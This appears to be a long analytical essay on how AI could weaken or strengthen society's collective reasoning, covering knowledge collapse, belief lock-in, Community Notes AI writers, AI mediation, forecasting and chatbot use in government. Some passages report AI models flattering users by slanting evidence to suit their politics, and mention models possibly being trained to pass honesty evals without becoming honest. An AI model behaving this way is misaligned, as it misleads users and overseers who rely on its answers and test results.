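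The model also assumes that advice about someone's situation is worthless without general knowledge. That fits an investor who must decide what to do with a recommendation, but it fits less well if an AI system makes the whole decision and the investment does well whether or not its owner understands markets. People would then depend on a system they couldn't check, but their decisions wouldn't get worse in the way the model predicts.

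The assumption most likely to fail is that only people produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that adds a fixed amount of its own to *bNe* in each period. In the example, people contribute about 11 units per period before AI arrives. If AI contributed 5 and people stopped learning completely, society would still get the general question right 97% of the time. If AI contributed only 1, society would still be right 90% of the time. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to find new knowledge most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in games, the search for faster algorithms and formal mathematical proofs. They are more doubtful about fields where checking is slow or expensive. Politics and ethics seem even less promising, because there is no agreed way to check the answers.

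AI may also help people pool what they know. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes extremely accurate, unless pooling improves very quickly. When α is 1.2, pooling would have to become about 12 times as effective with each extra unit of accuracy to prevent this.

The model does not specify the length of a period. If each period is a new cohort of professionals, six periods could span several decades, and little of the decline would occur during a two-year delay. General knowledge goes out of date much faster in software than in anatomy, so the speed of collapse would also vary by field.

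Some evidence suggests that people contribute less to public knowledge when they have AI. A study cited in *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (Ghafouri, 2025) found that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 16% in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a similar finding for Wikipedia, where people read and wrote less about subjects that ChatGPT covers well. These findings support the first step of the argument, but fewer posts don't necessarily mean less knowledge, because the site may have already answered many of the missing Stack Overflow questions.

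### Models that learn from their own users

Developers train chatbots on what people write and which replies they prefer, and people learn from the chatbots. *AI Systematically Rewires the Flow of Ideas* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes AI as a producer, mediator and receiver of information. Suppose a chatbot tells thousands of people that closing small libraries saves money, and some of them repeat this online. A developer may then train the next model on their posts as if the posts were independent evidence. This would count the original evidence twice and lead the new model to make the claim more confidently.

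In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, *n* people estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making noisy measurements, and they all consult the same AI, which forms its estimate partly from theirs. The AI gives weight *λ*₁ to each person's stated confidence, and each person gives weight *λ*₂ to the AI's. Each pass from the people to the AI and back therefore multiplies borrowed confidence by *nλ*₁*λ*₂.

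If that number is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than the new evidence, so early errors are never corrected. With 100 people, the number exceeds 1 whenever both weights exceed 0.1. If both are 0.11, each round trip multiplies the borrowed confidence by 1.21, and ten round trips multiply it by almost seven.

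The result shows only that the group will never reach the exact truth, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If 100 people make independent early errors, these mostly cancel, and the belief they lock in may be only slightly wrong. The danger is greater if people start with a shared bias, or if the facts change after everyone has become certain. The model also assumes that nobody realises the AI has been learning from them. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from people, could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

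They also simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, played by a small language model. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. The artificial people repeatedly consulted an authority they took for an expert, but it only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, their opinions started out varied and converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the artificial people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived to contradict it. The simulation shows how language models merge opinions, and real people may change their minds less easily.

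Qiu and colleagues then looked for the loop in about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages into a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches, and measured variety by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts usually were. They focused mainly on concepts about morality, politics or religion. Variety in these fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users.

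The trend in variety turned downwards at all three of the website's switches to a newer version of a model that had enough data to test. Among the most active users, all six measures of variety were lower after updates, though only two were significantly lower statistically. Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People may have used the newer versions for different tasks. The messages also show what people asked a chatbot about, which may differ from what they believed.

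### Sameness in writing and ideas

The evidence that AI makes people's work more alike is stronger than the evidence that it locks in their beliefs. According to Ghafouri, studies of academic writing, professional communication, visual art and brainstorming consistently show that AI can make individuals more productive while narrowing the range of what they produce together. In one study Ghafouri cites, workers on an online task site wrote much more similar text when they used language models. Acemoglu and colleagues mention another in which people who used ChatGPT wrote more similar essays.

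Users may not notice that their ideas are becoming more alike, because a chatbot can increase the variety that each of them sees. It might give Marta five arguments for keeping the library, including three she wouldn't have thought of, and then give her neighbours the same five.

The sameness comes partly from training. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that post-training favours answers that people find helpful and uncontroversial, which narrows the range of ideas a model offers. They cite a study in which language models could imitate many writing styles but expressed a narrower range of ideas than people did. Training a model to reach correct answers can also reduce the number of different ways it reaches them.

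It also comes from users, who often have good reason to accept the first answer. In Ghafouri's account, a person compares the chance of success and the effort required with and without AI. Let *B* be the value of success, *p* the probability of success alone, *m* the probability of success with the AI's answer, and *c* the value of the effort saved. The person accepts the answer if (*m* − *p*)*B* + *c* is positive, a calculation that leaves out the loss of variety. If *B* is 100, *p* is 80%, *m* is 70% and *c* is 14, the total is 4, so the person accepts an answer that they know is less reliable than their own.

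Companies that want AI to make scientific discoveries have a reason to train models that produce more varied ideas. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect little incentive to do this for government communications, law or everyday conversation, where people often prefer a safe and consistent answer.

Standardisation might even help people combine ideas from different fields. Ghafouri argues that when AI puts specialist knowledge into a common form, an engineer can more easily use an idea from biology. Variety could then fall within each field but rise overall. He thinks this would happen only if people questioned and recombined what AI gave them. His argument is theoretical, and simply accepting AI's answers takes much less work.

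### Chatbots as a common source

A more hopeful view is that some convergence would benefit society. Social media feeds can reward whatever gets attention, whereas a general-purpose chatbot draws on a huge body of text, including textbooks and scientific papers. If people on opposite sides of politics ask it whether vaccines cause autism, both may get an answer close to what experts think. On this view, chatbots could reverse some of the fragmentation that people blame on social media.

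The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments where chatbots weakened conspiracy beliefs or made political views less extreme, the researchers had told the chatbots to argue. A more direct test would randomly give some people an ordinary chatbot for a year and measure whether their beliefs moved closer to those of experts and to each other's.

There may also be less damage to repair than people suppose. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think recent fears about filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people only what they agree with, were overstated. They cite evidence that people are less politically segregated online than in their face-to-face social networks.

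Chatbots could also fragment opinion further by adapting to each user. In one study that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, models became less accurate when users revealed that they believed misinformation. In another, a model that had guessed a user's politics kept adjusting its wording even on unrelated topics. An assistant that remembers years of conversations could adapt more thoroughly. Marchal and colleagues warn that personalised AI agents might keep people from ever encountering unfamiliar views. People might pick up the same phrases and arguments from a shared model and, at the same time, grow more certain of opposite conclusions.

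Even if everyone converged, they might not converge on expert opinion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured some political positions over others and reflected the ideology of their creators. A government that controlled its country's main chatbot could use it to get people to agree on the government's version of events.

### When convergence stops error correction

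Whether convergence is a gain depends on how accurate the common source is and how quickly its mistakes are corrected. Suppose the public is wrong on 40% of factual questions and experts are wrong on 9%. Each year, 2% of the experts' correct answers go out of date and researchers fix 20% of the wrong ones, which keeps the experts' error rate at about 9%. If a chatbot passed on expert opinion perfectly, the public would immediately be far better informed.

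But suppose researchers also rely on the chatbot, stop looking for mistakes that it doesn't mention, and fix only 2% of wrong answers a year. The error rate would rise to 12% after two years, 23% after ten, and 40% after about 35. Because the gain comes immediately and the loss builds up slowly, convergence on expert opinion would probably improve factual beliefs over a short delay, even if it badly damaged error correction. These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much AI changes the rate at which a society finds its mistakes.

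Correction depends on people who have some reason to doubt the common answer and can make others listen. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that when a newspaper prints something false, its competitors can say so in public. A chatbot's mistakes occur in millions of private conversations, where nobody else sees them. Researchers could make up for this by regularly asking the main chatbots the same questions and publishing the answers. Developers could also train models to mention serious disagreement among experts.

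Variety of views also matters most where experts are least reliable. It does little harm if everyone gives the same answer about the boiling point of water, but if everyone relies on the same forecast of how an untested AI system will behave, they may all miss the same danger.

Convergence on values is riskier than convergence on facts, because events rarely show that a moral view is wrong. Qiu and colleagues give support for slavery as an example of a harmful belief a population might settle on. A chatbot that had learned its morals from a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery would probably have defended it, and opponents would have found it harder to be heard. People who build transformative AI after years of consulting similar models may share moral blind spots and take their agreement as a sign that they are right.

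### Whether the effects amplify one another

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) brings many of these concerns together. Some of its 30 authors ran the experiments on persuasion, feeds and companions described earlier. The paper identifies three main ways AI could make a society worse at forming accurate beliefs and reasoning well: persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops between people and AI systems. It argues that these probably amplify one another, so the combined risk is greater than the separate effects suggest.

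People who stop practising a subject may be easier to mislead about it. Once misled, they write posts that repeat the error, and developers train new models on those posts. If other people then find the same claim wherever they look, checking it will seem pointless, and they will leave more of their thinking to AI.

Researchers have measured several of the separate effects, but they know much less about how each one changes the others:

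- **Offloading and persuasion.** Confident people's better resistance to a model's bad arguments fits the idea that lost skill makes people easier to mislead. But nobody had caused the unsure people to lose any skill.
- **Persuasion and feedback.** Biased writing assistants changed what people wrote and thought. No experiment has followed those changes into a later model and back to new users.
- **Feedback and offloading.** The model of knowledge collapse explains why a smaller stock of general knowledge would discourage learning. That part of it remains theoretical.

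Other proposed links are also untested. Chatbots that seem human might encourage people to hand over more of their thinking, but Freire and colleagues say nobody has yet established that this causes people to keep doing so. Liu and colleagues present their trials as evidence that AI could gradually displace people from decisions by weakening their abilities, but short trials of individuals cannot show what happens to a society.

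An experiment could directly test one of the links, whether offloading amplifies persuasion. Researchers would randomly assign people to do their reading and writing with or without AI for six months, then have a chatbot try to persuade everyone. If the chatbot moved the AI users by 12 points and the others by nine, offloading would have amplified persuasion, but not if it moved both groups by nine. Testing the full loop would take longer because it would have to include training a new model.

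Amplification could also be beneficial. Yang and colleagues think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier technology, though not by default, and *ai for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* argues that feedback loops could make a society's reasoning much better or much worse. If chatbots helped people spot bad arguments, those people might write more accurate posts and give developers better feedback, and the next models would learn from both.

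## AI tools for finding the truth and deliberating

The chatbots, feeds and companions described so far change people's reasoning mostly as a side effect. Developers could also build AI specifically to help people find out what is true and make decisions together. If such tools worked and spread during a delay, the builders might reason better at its end than at its start.

### Why a delay could leave people wiser

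Suppose a town council says that closing the library will save £200,000 a year. Checking this means finding the accounts, seeing whether the figure leaves out redundancy payments, and looking at what happened in other towns that closed their libraries. Few residents would spend a weekend on this. An AI tool could do it in minutes for every figure in the debate and show its sources. Councillors who knew residents had such a tool would also have a reason to be careful with their figures.

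In *Project ideas* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden suggests that AI has two further advantages over human investigators. If alignment research goes well, people could be more confident that an AI system is trying to report the truth than they can be about most humans. Researchers can also control a model's training data, so they can test it on questions whose answers it could not have learned from that data.

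Better reasoning may also lead to better tools. Forethought argues that good tools and information help people recognise what else would improve their reasoning, and that people with bad ones find it harder to escape them. If so, a good start during a delay could matter a lot.

Tools that help people find the truth could matter a great deal if mistakes cause most of the danger from AI. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden argues that most of the risk of AI taking over comes from "unforced errors", since hardly anyone powerful wants it to happen but many underestimate the risk. He says his estimate of that risk would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. In the earlier illustration, halving the risk of catastrophe took two years of safety work. Finnveden's estimate is a personal judgement, though,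 and no existing tool comes close to making everyone well calibrated.

### Making AI better at conveying truth than falsehood

A tool that makes people easier to convince is useful only if it convinces them of true things more often than false ones. Finnveden calls this asymmetric persuasion, and he wants developers to improve AI's ability to persuade people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything, true or false.

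Ordinary training won't reliably produce AI that helps people find the truth, because it is easier to measure whether someone has changed their mind than whether their new belief is true. Finnveden suggests several ways to correct for this. Developers could have a model break its argument into small steps, so that people can check a few at random and distrust any claim that lacks such support. They could also look for ways to extract information that a model has but leaves out of its answers. Researchers could run experiments on questions with known answers to learn which kinds of argument lead people to the truth and which are equally persuasive for true and false conclusions. A model could then warn people about the second kind.

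In the earlier example, a chatbot convinced unsure people 80% of the time when it was right and 79% of the time when it was wrong. If checking its steps cut the 79% to 20%, someone who started at 50% and found the chatbot convincing could reasonably be 80% confident that it was right (0.8/(0.8 + 0.2)). The chatbot would be no better at arguing for true conclusions, but people would have a good reason to listen to it.

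For politics and ethics, the plan is to find methods that work on questions where researchers can check the answer, then trust those methods on questions where they can't. The second step is untested. Finnveden is optimistic about it, but a style of argument that leads people to the right answer about last year's inflation may not do so for the moral status of animals.

### Forethought's five designs

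Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five tools that near-term AI might make possible:

| Design | What people would see | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | A short note beside misleading content anywhere online | Getting people to adopt it and trust only good versions |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on sentences that are persuasive but misleading, or that misrepresent a source | The cost of checking everything someone reads |
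| Reliability tracking | A public figure's record of accurate claims, correct predictions and kept promises | Vague claims, lawsuits and attacks from people with bad records |
| Epistemic virtue evals | Published scores for AI systems on bias, flattery, calibration and clarity | Most people will never look at them |
| Provenance tracing | The chain of sources and assumptions behind a claim | Inferring links that the author left out |

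Cost is a problem for some of these tools but not others. Forethought guesses that checking a post and drafting a note would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is trivial if thousands of people read the note. Rhetoric highlighting is more expensive because it examines every sentence. If the tool made five calls of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for each sentence, it would use about 3 million tokens for an hour's reading of 30 pages with 20 sentences each. At late-2025 prices, that would cost at least a dollar and perhaps hundreds of dollars. Highlighting could still be worth the cost for a newspaper, a court or a parliamentary committee, because many people rely on their documents.

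The evals are the most relevant to the problems described earlier. One method is a flip test, in which the tester swaps the party or company attached to an otherwise identical proposal and checks whether the model's opinion changes. A similar test reverses which answer would flatter the user. Journalists could publish the results, and developers could work to improve them. But developers might train models to do well on the tests without making them more honest, so Forethought suggests changing the methods from time to time.

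### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes is the closest thing to a working version of these designs. X began piloting it in January 2021. Volunteers write short, sourced notes on posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

A simple majority vote would let the larger political side attach whatever notes it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

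*r*ᵤₙ = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here *μ* is the baseline for all ratings and *i*ᵤ is how generously the person rates. The algorithm infers *f*ᵤ, the person's viewpoint, from their past ratings. On X, this viewpoint largely matches politics, with negative numbers on the left. *f*ₙ is how much the note appeals to one side. The remaining term, *i*ₙ, is the note's helpfulness score. The algorithm chooses the numbers that best fit all the ratings, and X shows a note publicly if *i*ₙ is high enough.

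Suppose 70 left-leaning people (*f*ᵤ = −1) and 30 right-leaning people (*f*ᵤ = 1) rate two notes. Let *μ* be 0.4, and assume everyone is equally generous (*i*ᵤ = 0).

| | Helpful to the left | Helpful to the right | Helpful overall | *f*ₙ | *i*ₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 20% | 76% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A would win a vote, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to politics and gives Note B the higher score.

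Agreement between people with different politics is evidence that a note is accurate but doesn't guarantee it, because both sides can share a mistake. Still, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. It cites other work in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46% after a note appeared. Speed has been the bigger problem, since a volunteer has to notice a post, research it and write a note before the post goes viral.

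### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outsiders connect AI writers to Community Notes. An AI writer gets a feed of posts that users have questioned and submits notes on them, and human volunteers still decide which notes appear. Each writer's daily limit depends on its net success rate (helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, as a share of the total). A writer with a rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

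Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's owner, SpaceXAI, report on the largest of these writers, the company's own Community Writer. It first predicts which posts could get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that look weak or badly sourced. After submission, another model monitors the ratings and deletes notes that are likely to fail. In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those rated helpful, while using only 22% of the volunteers' ratings. On posts where someone else also proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time.

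The number of helpful notes per day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers arrived. Some of that growth might have happened without them, and people may write fewer notes when an AI has already written one. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no human note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that volunteers found the AI's note good enough. That saves volunteers effort, but it is also the first step towards knowledge collapse. For now, people are still contributing a lot, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI note.

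*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides a more independent test. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer, ran it on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher. Raters' tags suggested they found the AI's notes less biased and better sourced.

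AI notes appealed to most raters, but their advantage over human notes was much smaller on the right. In Li and Bakker's statistical model, a rater with viewpoint *f* scores AI notes higher than human notes by 0.104 − 0.087*f* − 0.190*f*². The difference is 0.10 for someone fairly left-wing (*f* = −0.5) but 0.01 for someone equally right-wing, and the model predicts that raters beyond about *f* = 0.55 prefer human notes.

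About 13% of AI notes were rated helpful enough to appear publicly, compared with 18% of human notes. Timing probably explains some of the gap. The AI could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The algorithm pulls every score towards zero, most strongly when a note has few ratings. In a simplified version, a note that would score *i* with unlimited ratings scores *i* × *k*/(*k* + *λ*) after *k* ratings, where *λ* sets the strength of the pull. If *λ* is 5 and *i* is 0.3, a note with 22 ratings scores 0.24 and one with 51 scores 0.27. When Li and Bakker used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes, at 0.21 compared with 0.18.

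X has also tried having people and AI write notes together. Grok drafts a note, volunteers suggest changes and Grok revises it. De, Slaughter and colleagues analysed 19,146 versions of such notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). Suggestions made the notes more helpful, especially when they challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes were rated helpful less often than notes written by people or AI alone, largely because too few volunteers took part. A better model wouldn't solve this, because people would still need to spend time rating and correcting notes.

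All of these writers try to produce notes that people will approve of, much as developers train chatbots on their users' approval. Bridging makes seeking approval safer, because a note written to please one side will do badly with the other. Bridging protects less well against an AI writer that learns to sound neutral and well sourced when it is wrong. Li and Bakker's results show how raters judged the notes. Professional fact-checkers would have to examine a random sample to find out how accurate the notes were.

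### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

Many X users now reply to a post to ask Grok whether it is true. This is faster than waiting for a Community Note, but the answer comes from one model and doesn't need approval from people with opposing political views. The model's developer can also change its slant without telling users.

Li and Bakker cite controlled tests in which language models wrote fact-checks about as good as people's, and sometimes better, in far less time. In their own test, the AI's advantage was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are easy to find. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which may be the fastest-growing kind of misinformation during a delay.

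A correct answer may not change what people believe. The chatbots that reduced conspiracy beliefs responded to each person's reasons over several messages, whereas a reply under a post usually corrects one claim. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse note in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people can keep a political view, or hold it more firmly, after someone corrects a fact it seemed to depend on. The evidence on Community Notes is mainly about sharing, and someone can delete a misleading post to avoid embarrassment without changing their mind.

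### The Habermas Machine

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion. It works in five steps:

1. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a political question.
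2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a simulated vote picks the winner.
4. The members read the winning draft and criticise it.
5. The language model uses their criticisms to write new drafts, and the process selects a final statement.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to ones by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Their opinions also moved closer together. The successful statements reflected the majority's view but included the minority's objections. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

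The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group could agree on a statement that rests on a false belief. The second model is also trained to find wording that people will endorse, which is often vague. But the members see the draft and can object before it becomes final. By the process standard, that is a much better way to change someone's mind than having a writing assistant finish their sentences.

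The main attraction of such tools is scale. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, because they need venues, trained facilitators and payments to participants. The platform Pol.is already groups participants' opinions in real time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could involve far more people by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of comments and keeping discussions civil. They also warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views, and that people who use deliberation tools may prefer agreement to being challenged.

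They also point out that understanding other people's reasons takes time. If Marta sends an AI her opinion and gets back a summary of everyone else's, the council learns what residents think, but she has hardly deliberated with anyone. Traditional assemblies made people more knowledgeable and less hostile by having them spend hours listening to each other. AI summaries may not have the same effects.

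### AI forecasting

Good forecasts would help the builders judge the likely effects of a new system or policy. Forecasting is also one of the few parts of political judgement that researchers can score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a perfect one scores 0.

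In 2024, Finnveden cited one paper on language models approaching human-level forecasting and another in which a group of models rivalled the accuracy of a human crowd. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI that outperforms the best human forecasters. They suggest that a strong record on checkable questions could lead people to trust the same system on more controversial ones.

Building that record could take longer than building the forecaster. Suppose one AI system's Brier score is better than another's by 0.02 on average, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. It would take about 225 questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error. People could score the systems on that many questions about next week's news within days, but they would have to wait five years to score forecasts of a law's effects over five years, however many questions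 they asked.

Finnveden proposes testing AI forecasters on past events. Developers could train a model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it to predict what happened next. This is hard because websites often update old articles in ways that reveal later events. He also suggests training models on documents in date order, so that they practise predicting the future throughout their training. Developers would have to plan for this before an expensive training run, and a delay would give them time to try it on small models first.

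### Whether AI helps with the hardest questions

Wei Dai doubts that this kind of progress will reach the questions that matter most. He thinks AI is speeding up fields with quick and easy feedback, such as coding and mathematics, while doing little for philosophy, long-term strategy or even economics. AI improves fastest where a computer can check its answers. Dai reports that he still can't trust an AI system to judge the conclusions of a paper from a field he doesn't know. He adds that AI can also improve quickly at manipulation, because people show almost immediately whether flattery or a plausible argument has worked.

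If Dai is right, a delay could make people better informed about facts but also easier to manipulate, while giving them little help in deciding what transformative AI should do. Evidence from Community Notes partly fits his view. AI writers did best on subjects with authoritative sources, and Miller and colleagues found that human-written notes often did well on topics that were changing quickly or needed nuanced knowledge.

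Finnveden largely accepts Dai's diagnosis. He thinks that using AI to build technology usually involves better feedback, more precise mathematics and less political bias to correct for than using it to understand the world. He concludes that developers should make a special effort on forecasting, policy and philosophy, since commercial progress will favour other areas. Another reply to Dai is that AI systems are now weak at reasoning about their own thinking but have been improving. A comment on Forethought's essay suggests a third reply, that most of the work of finding the truth in public life is clerical. It consists of tracing sources, comparing accounts and collecting the best arguments on each side, and AI can do much of this without being wise.

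The last reply seems the strongest for a short delay because it depends on abilities that models already have. It doesn't fully answer Dai, because someone still has to weigh the arguments once AI has collected them. But people who already have the facts right can spend more of their time weighing the arguments.

### Whether people will choose honest AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to help, because they assume that people in an open market will prefer honest, truthful and reliable models, which gives developers a reason to supply them. A critic of their essay replies that people must first be able to recognise honesty, and that many might choose whatever is comforting. In the experiments on flattery, people tended to prefer chatbots that agreed with them and to think those chatbots unbiased, which supports the critic's view.

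However, an honest chatbot can succeed even if most users can't recognise honesty. Suppose it competes with a flattering one. If a tenth of users can tell which is honest and always choose it, while the rest prefer the flattering one by 55% to 45%, the honest chatbot still gets just over half the market (10% + 45% × 90%). Forethought's evals could enlarge the first group by giving journalists, schools and employers results to compare, but they would do little to sway people who knowingly prefer flattery.

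Market competition is also likely to reward honesty most where mistakes quickly hurt the user. Moorhouse points out that people can hold strange beliefs about the age of the Earth without suffering for it, but soon learn which side of the road to drive on. If a chatbot gives Marta the wrong train times, she will notice and perhaps switch to another. But if it misleads her about immigration, she may never find out, and even if she does, her single vote is unlikely to affect her own life. The areas where mistakes quickly hurt users are often the same ones in which Dai thinks AI is already improving.

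### Tools that nobody uses

Even a tool that works well can have little effect if people don't use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that fact-checking organisations have had limited influence because few people use or trust them. Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but they often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. Civil servants on sensitive work in Britain and America can't easily use the most powerful models available to the public.

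Few institutions have adopted human forecasting despite its usefulness. Finnveden thinks AI forecasting will be adopted more easily, because people are already used to scoring AI systems and because organisations will have a stronger reason to use forecasters that eventually do much better than their own experts. This may be truer of a hedge fund, which loses money when it is wrong, than of a minister who would rather not publish a forecast that a flagship policy has a 30% chance of working.

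Community Notes suggests that people can adopt a tool quickly once they trust the institution around it. The system took more than four years to grow from a small pilot into one that other platforms copied, but AI writers were producing most of the helpful notes within a year of their arrival. They didn't have to win the public's trust on their own, because the same volunteers and published algorithm still determined which notes were shown.

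### What a delay adds

Extra time may be more useful for earning trust in these tools than for building them. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* expects that as AI automates more research and development, anyone willing to use enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly. But forecasters will still need years to build a track record on long-range questions, and governments will need time to change their rules and train their staff.

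It also helps to start before anyone knows what results the tools will give. Finnveden argues that people with different political views may agree to trust a method while each side expects it to support them. Once an AI system has rated a popular policy as ineffective, the policy's supporters have a reason to call the system biased. A delay would give people more time to make such agreements, but this would help only if they used the time to do so.

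Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before anyone builds AGI. People using the right systems would then understand their situation better than anyone can now, and large-scale coordination might become feasible. Forethought thinks people could make this order of events more likely by investing in some technologies before others. A pause in training more capable models would help if developers of these tools kept working, but others could use the same time to improve propaganda.

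A drawback of delay is that the tools would have to run on weaker models. Suppose a tool built on existing models catches half of the serious errors in officials' briefings, and one built on the next generation would catch 80%. If 40% of officials would use the weaker tool after a two-year delay, but only 10% would be using the stronger one without a delay, the weaker tool would catch 20% of all the errors and the stronger one 8%. The comparison would reverse if the stronger tool were so obviously useful that most officials adopted it within months. It would also reverse for questions that weaker models can't help with at all, which Dai thinks include many of the questions about what transformative AI should be for.

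## Whose values and reasoning shape transformative AI

If two more years of chatbot use made the average adult slightly more self-righteous and slightly worse at spotting bad arguments, this would matter for transformative AI only if the change reached the people building it. These people might change in the same way because they use the same products, or voters might press them to act on worse beliefs. Young people who grew up with chatbots might take jobs in AI labs and government. Developers might also train later models on the changed public's writing and its ratings of model answers.

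### Legislators and civil servants

In a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, over 70% said they use AI, according to ITIF (2026), a technology think tank. A quarter of British civil servants who answered a staff survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton, *People Survey 2025*, 2026). That share was 57% at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which handles AI policy, and about 22% at the tax and benefits departments, according to Government Transformation's *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour*. So the officials closest to AI policy may also be among the heaviest users of AI.

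The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes similar habits among American legislators and their staff. The House of Representatives bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and about half are in use. One congresswoman's aide pasted a chatbot's answer into the public summary of an amendment, with the time stamp still attached. A subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. This matters more than the pasted summary because witnesses determine which arguments legislators hear. House rules forbid staff to let AI finalise legislation, but nobody the reporters asked knew of anyone punished for breaking the rules on AI. Congress is also supposed to regulate the companies that make these chatbots.

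Official texts contain traces of this use. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, trained a classifier to tell older parliamentary texts from AI-written versions of them. It flagged at least one paragraph in 15.5% of written statements in the British Parliament from 2026, compared with 2.4% of those from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the classifier still wrongly flags 2.4% of human texts, about 13% of the 2026 statements contain AI writing. When it classified whole texts instead of paragraphs, it flagged 2.1% of the British statements and 6.5% of Swedish motions. None of the texts disclosed AI use.

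AI writing seems to be most common where little depends on it. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, the blogger Decker estimates that AI largely wrote 3% of floor speeches but 26% of the congratulations, commentary and similar remarks that members add to the record.

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* by the campaigning research group AlgorithmWatch. He gives the chatbot some loose ideas, asks it to organise them and add two or three more, thinks about the result and repeats this four or five times. Using AI this way could change a politician's mind, while using it only to write a speech need not. When AlgorithmWatch requested his official prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. Official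 records may therefore miss the chatbot use that most influences decisions.

AlgorithmWatch also tested how language models answer questions officials might ask. In one test, a policy analyst wanted help replying to two politicians' offices about AI regulation. The centre-left office favoured strong rules and the centre-right one worried about their cost, but both asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model's answer was strong regulation for the first office and caution for the second, with medium confidence each time. The emails revealed the politicians' opinions as well as their names, so this looks like ordinary sycophancy. The tests were small, and similar changes did not always reverse the answer. But some government guidance advises officials to tell a chatbot whom a briefing is for, which could slant its account of the evidence even if nobody asks for that.

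### Inside the laboratories

Staff at AI labs probably rely on AI more than any legislator does. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although that figure comes from ratings by its own models. OpenAI says its systems can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still set the priorities.

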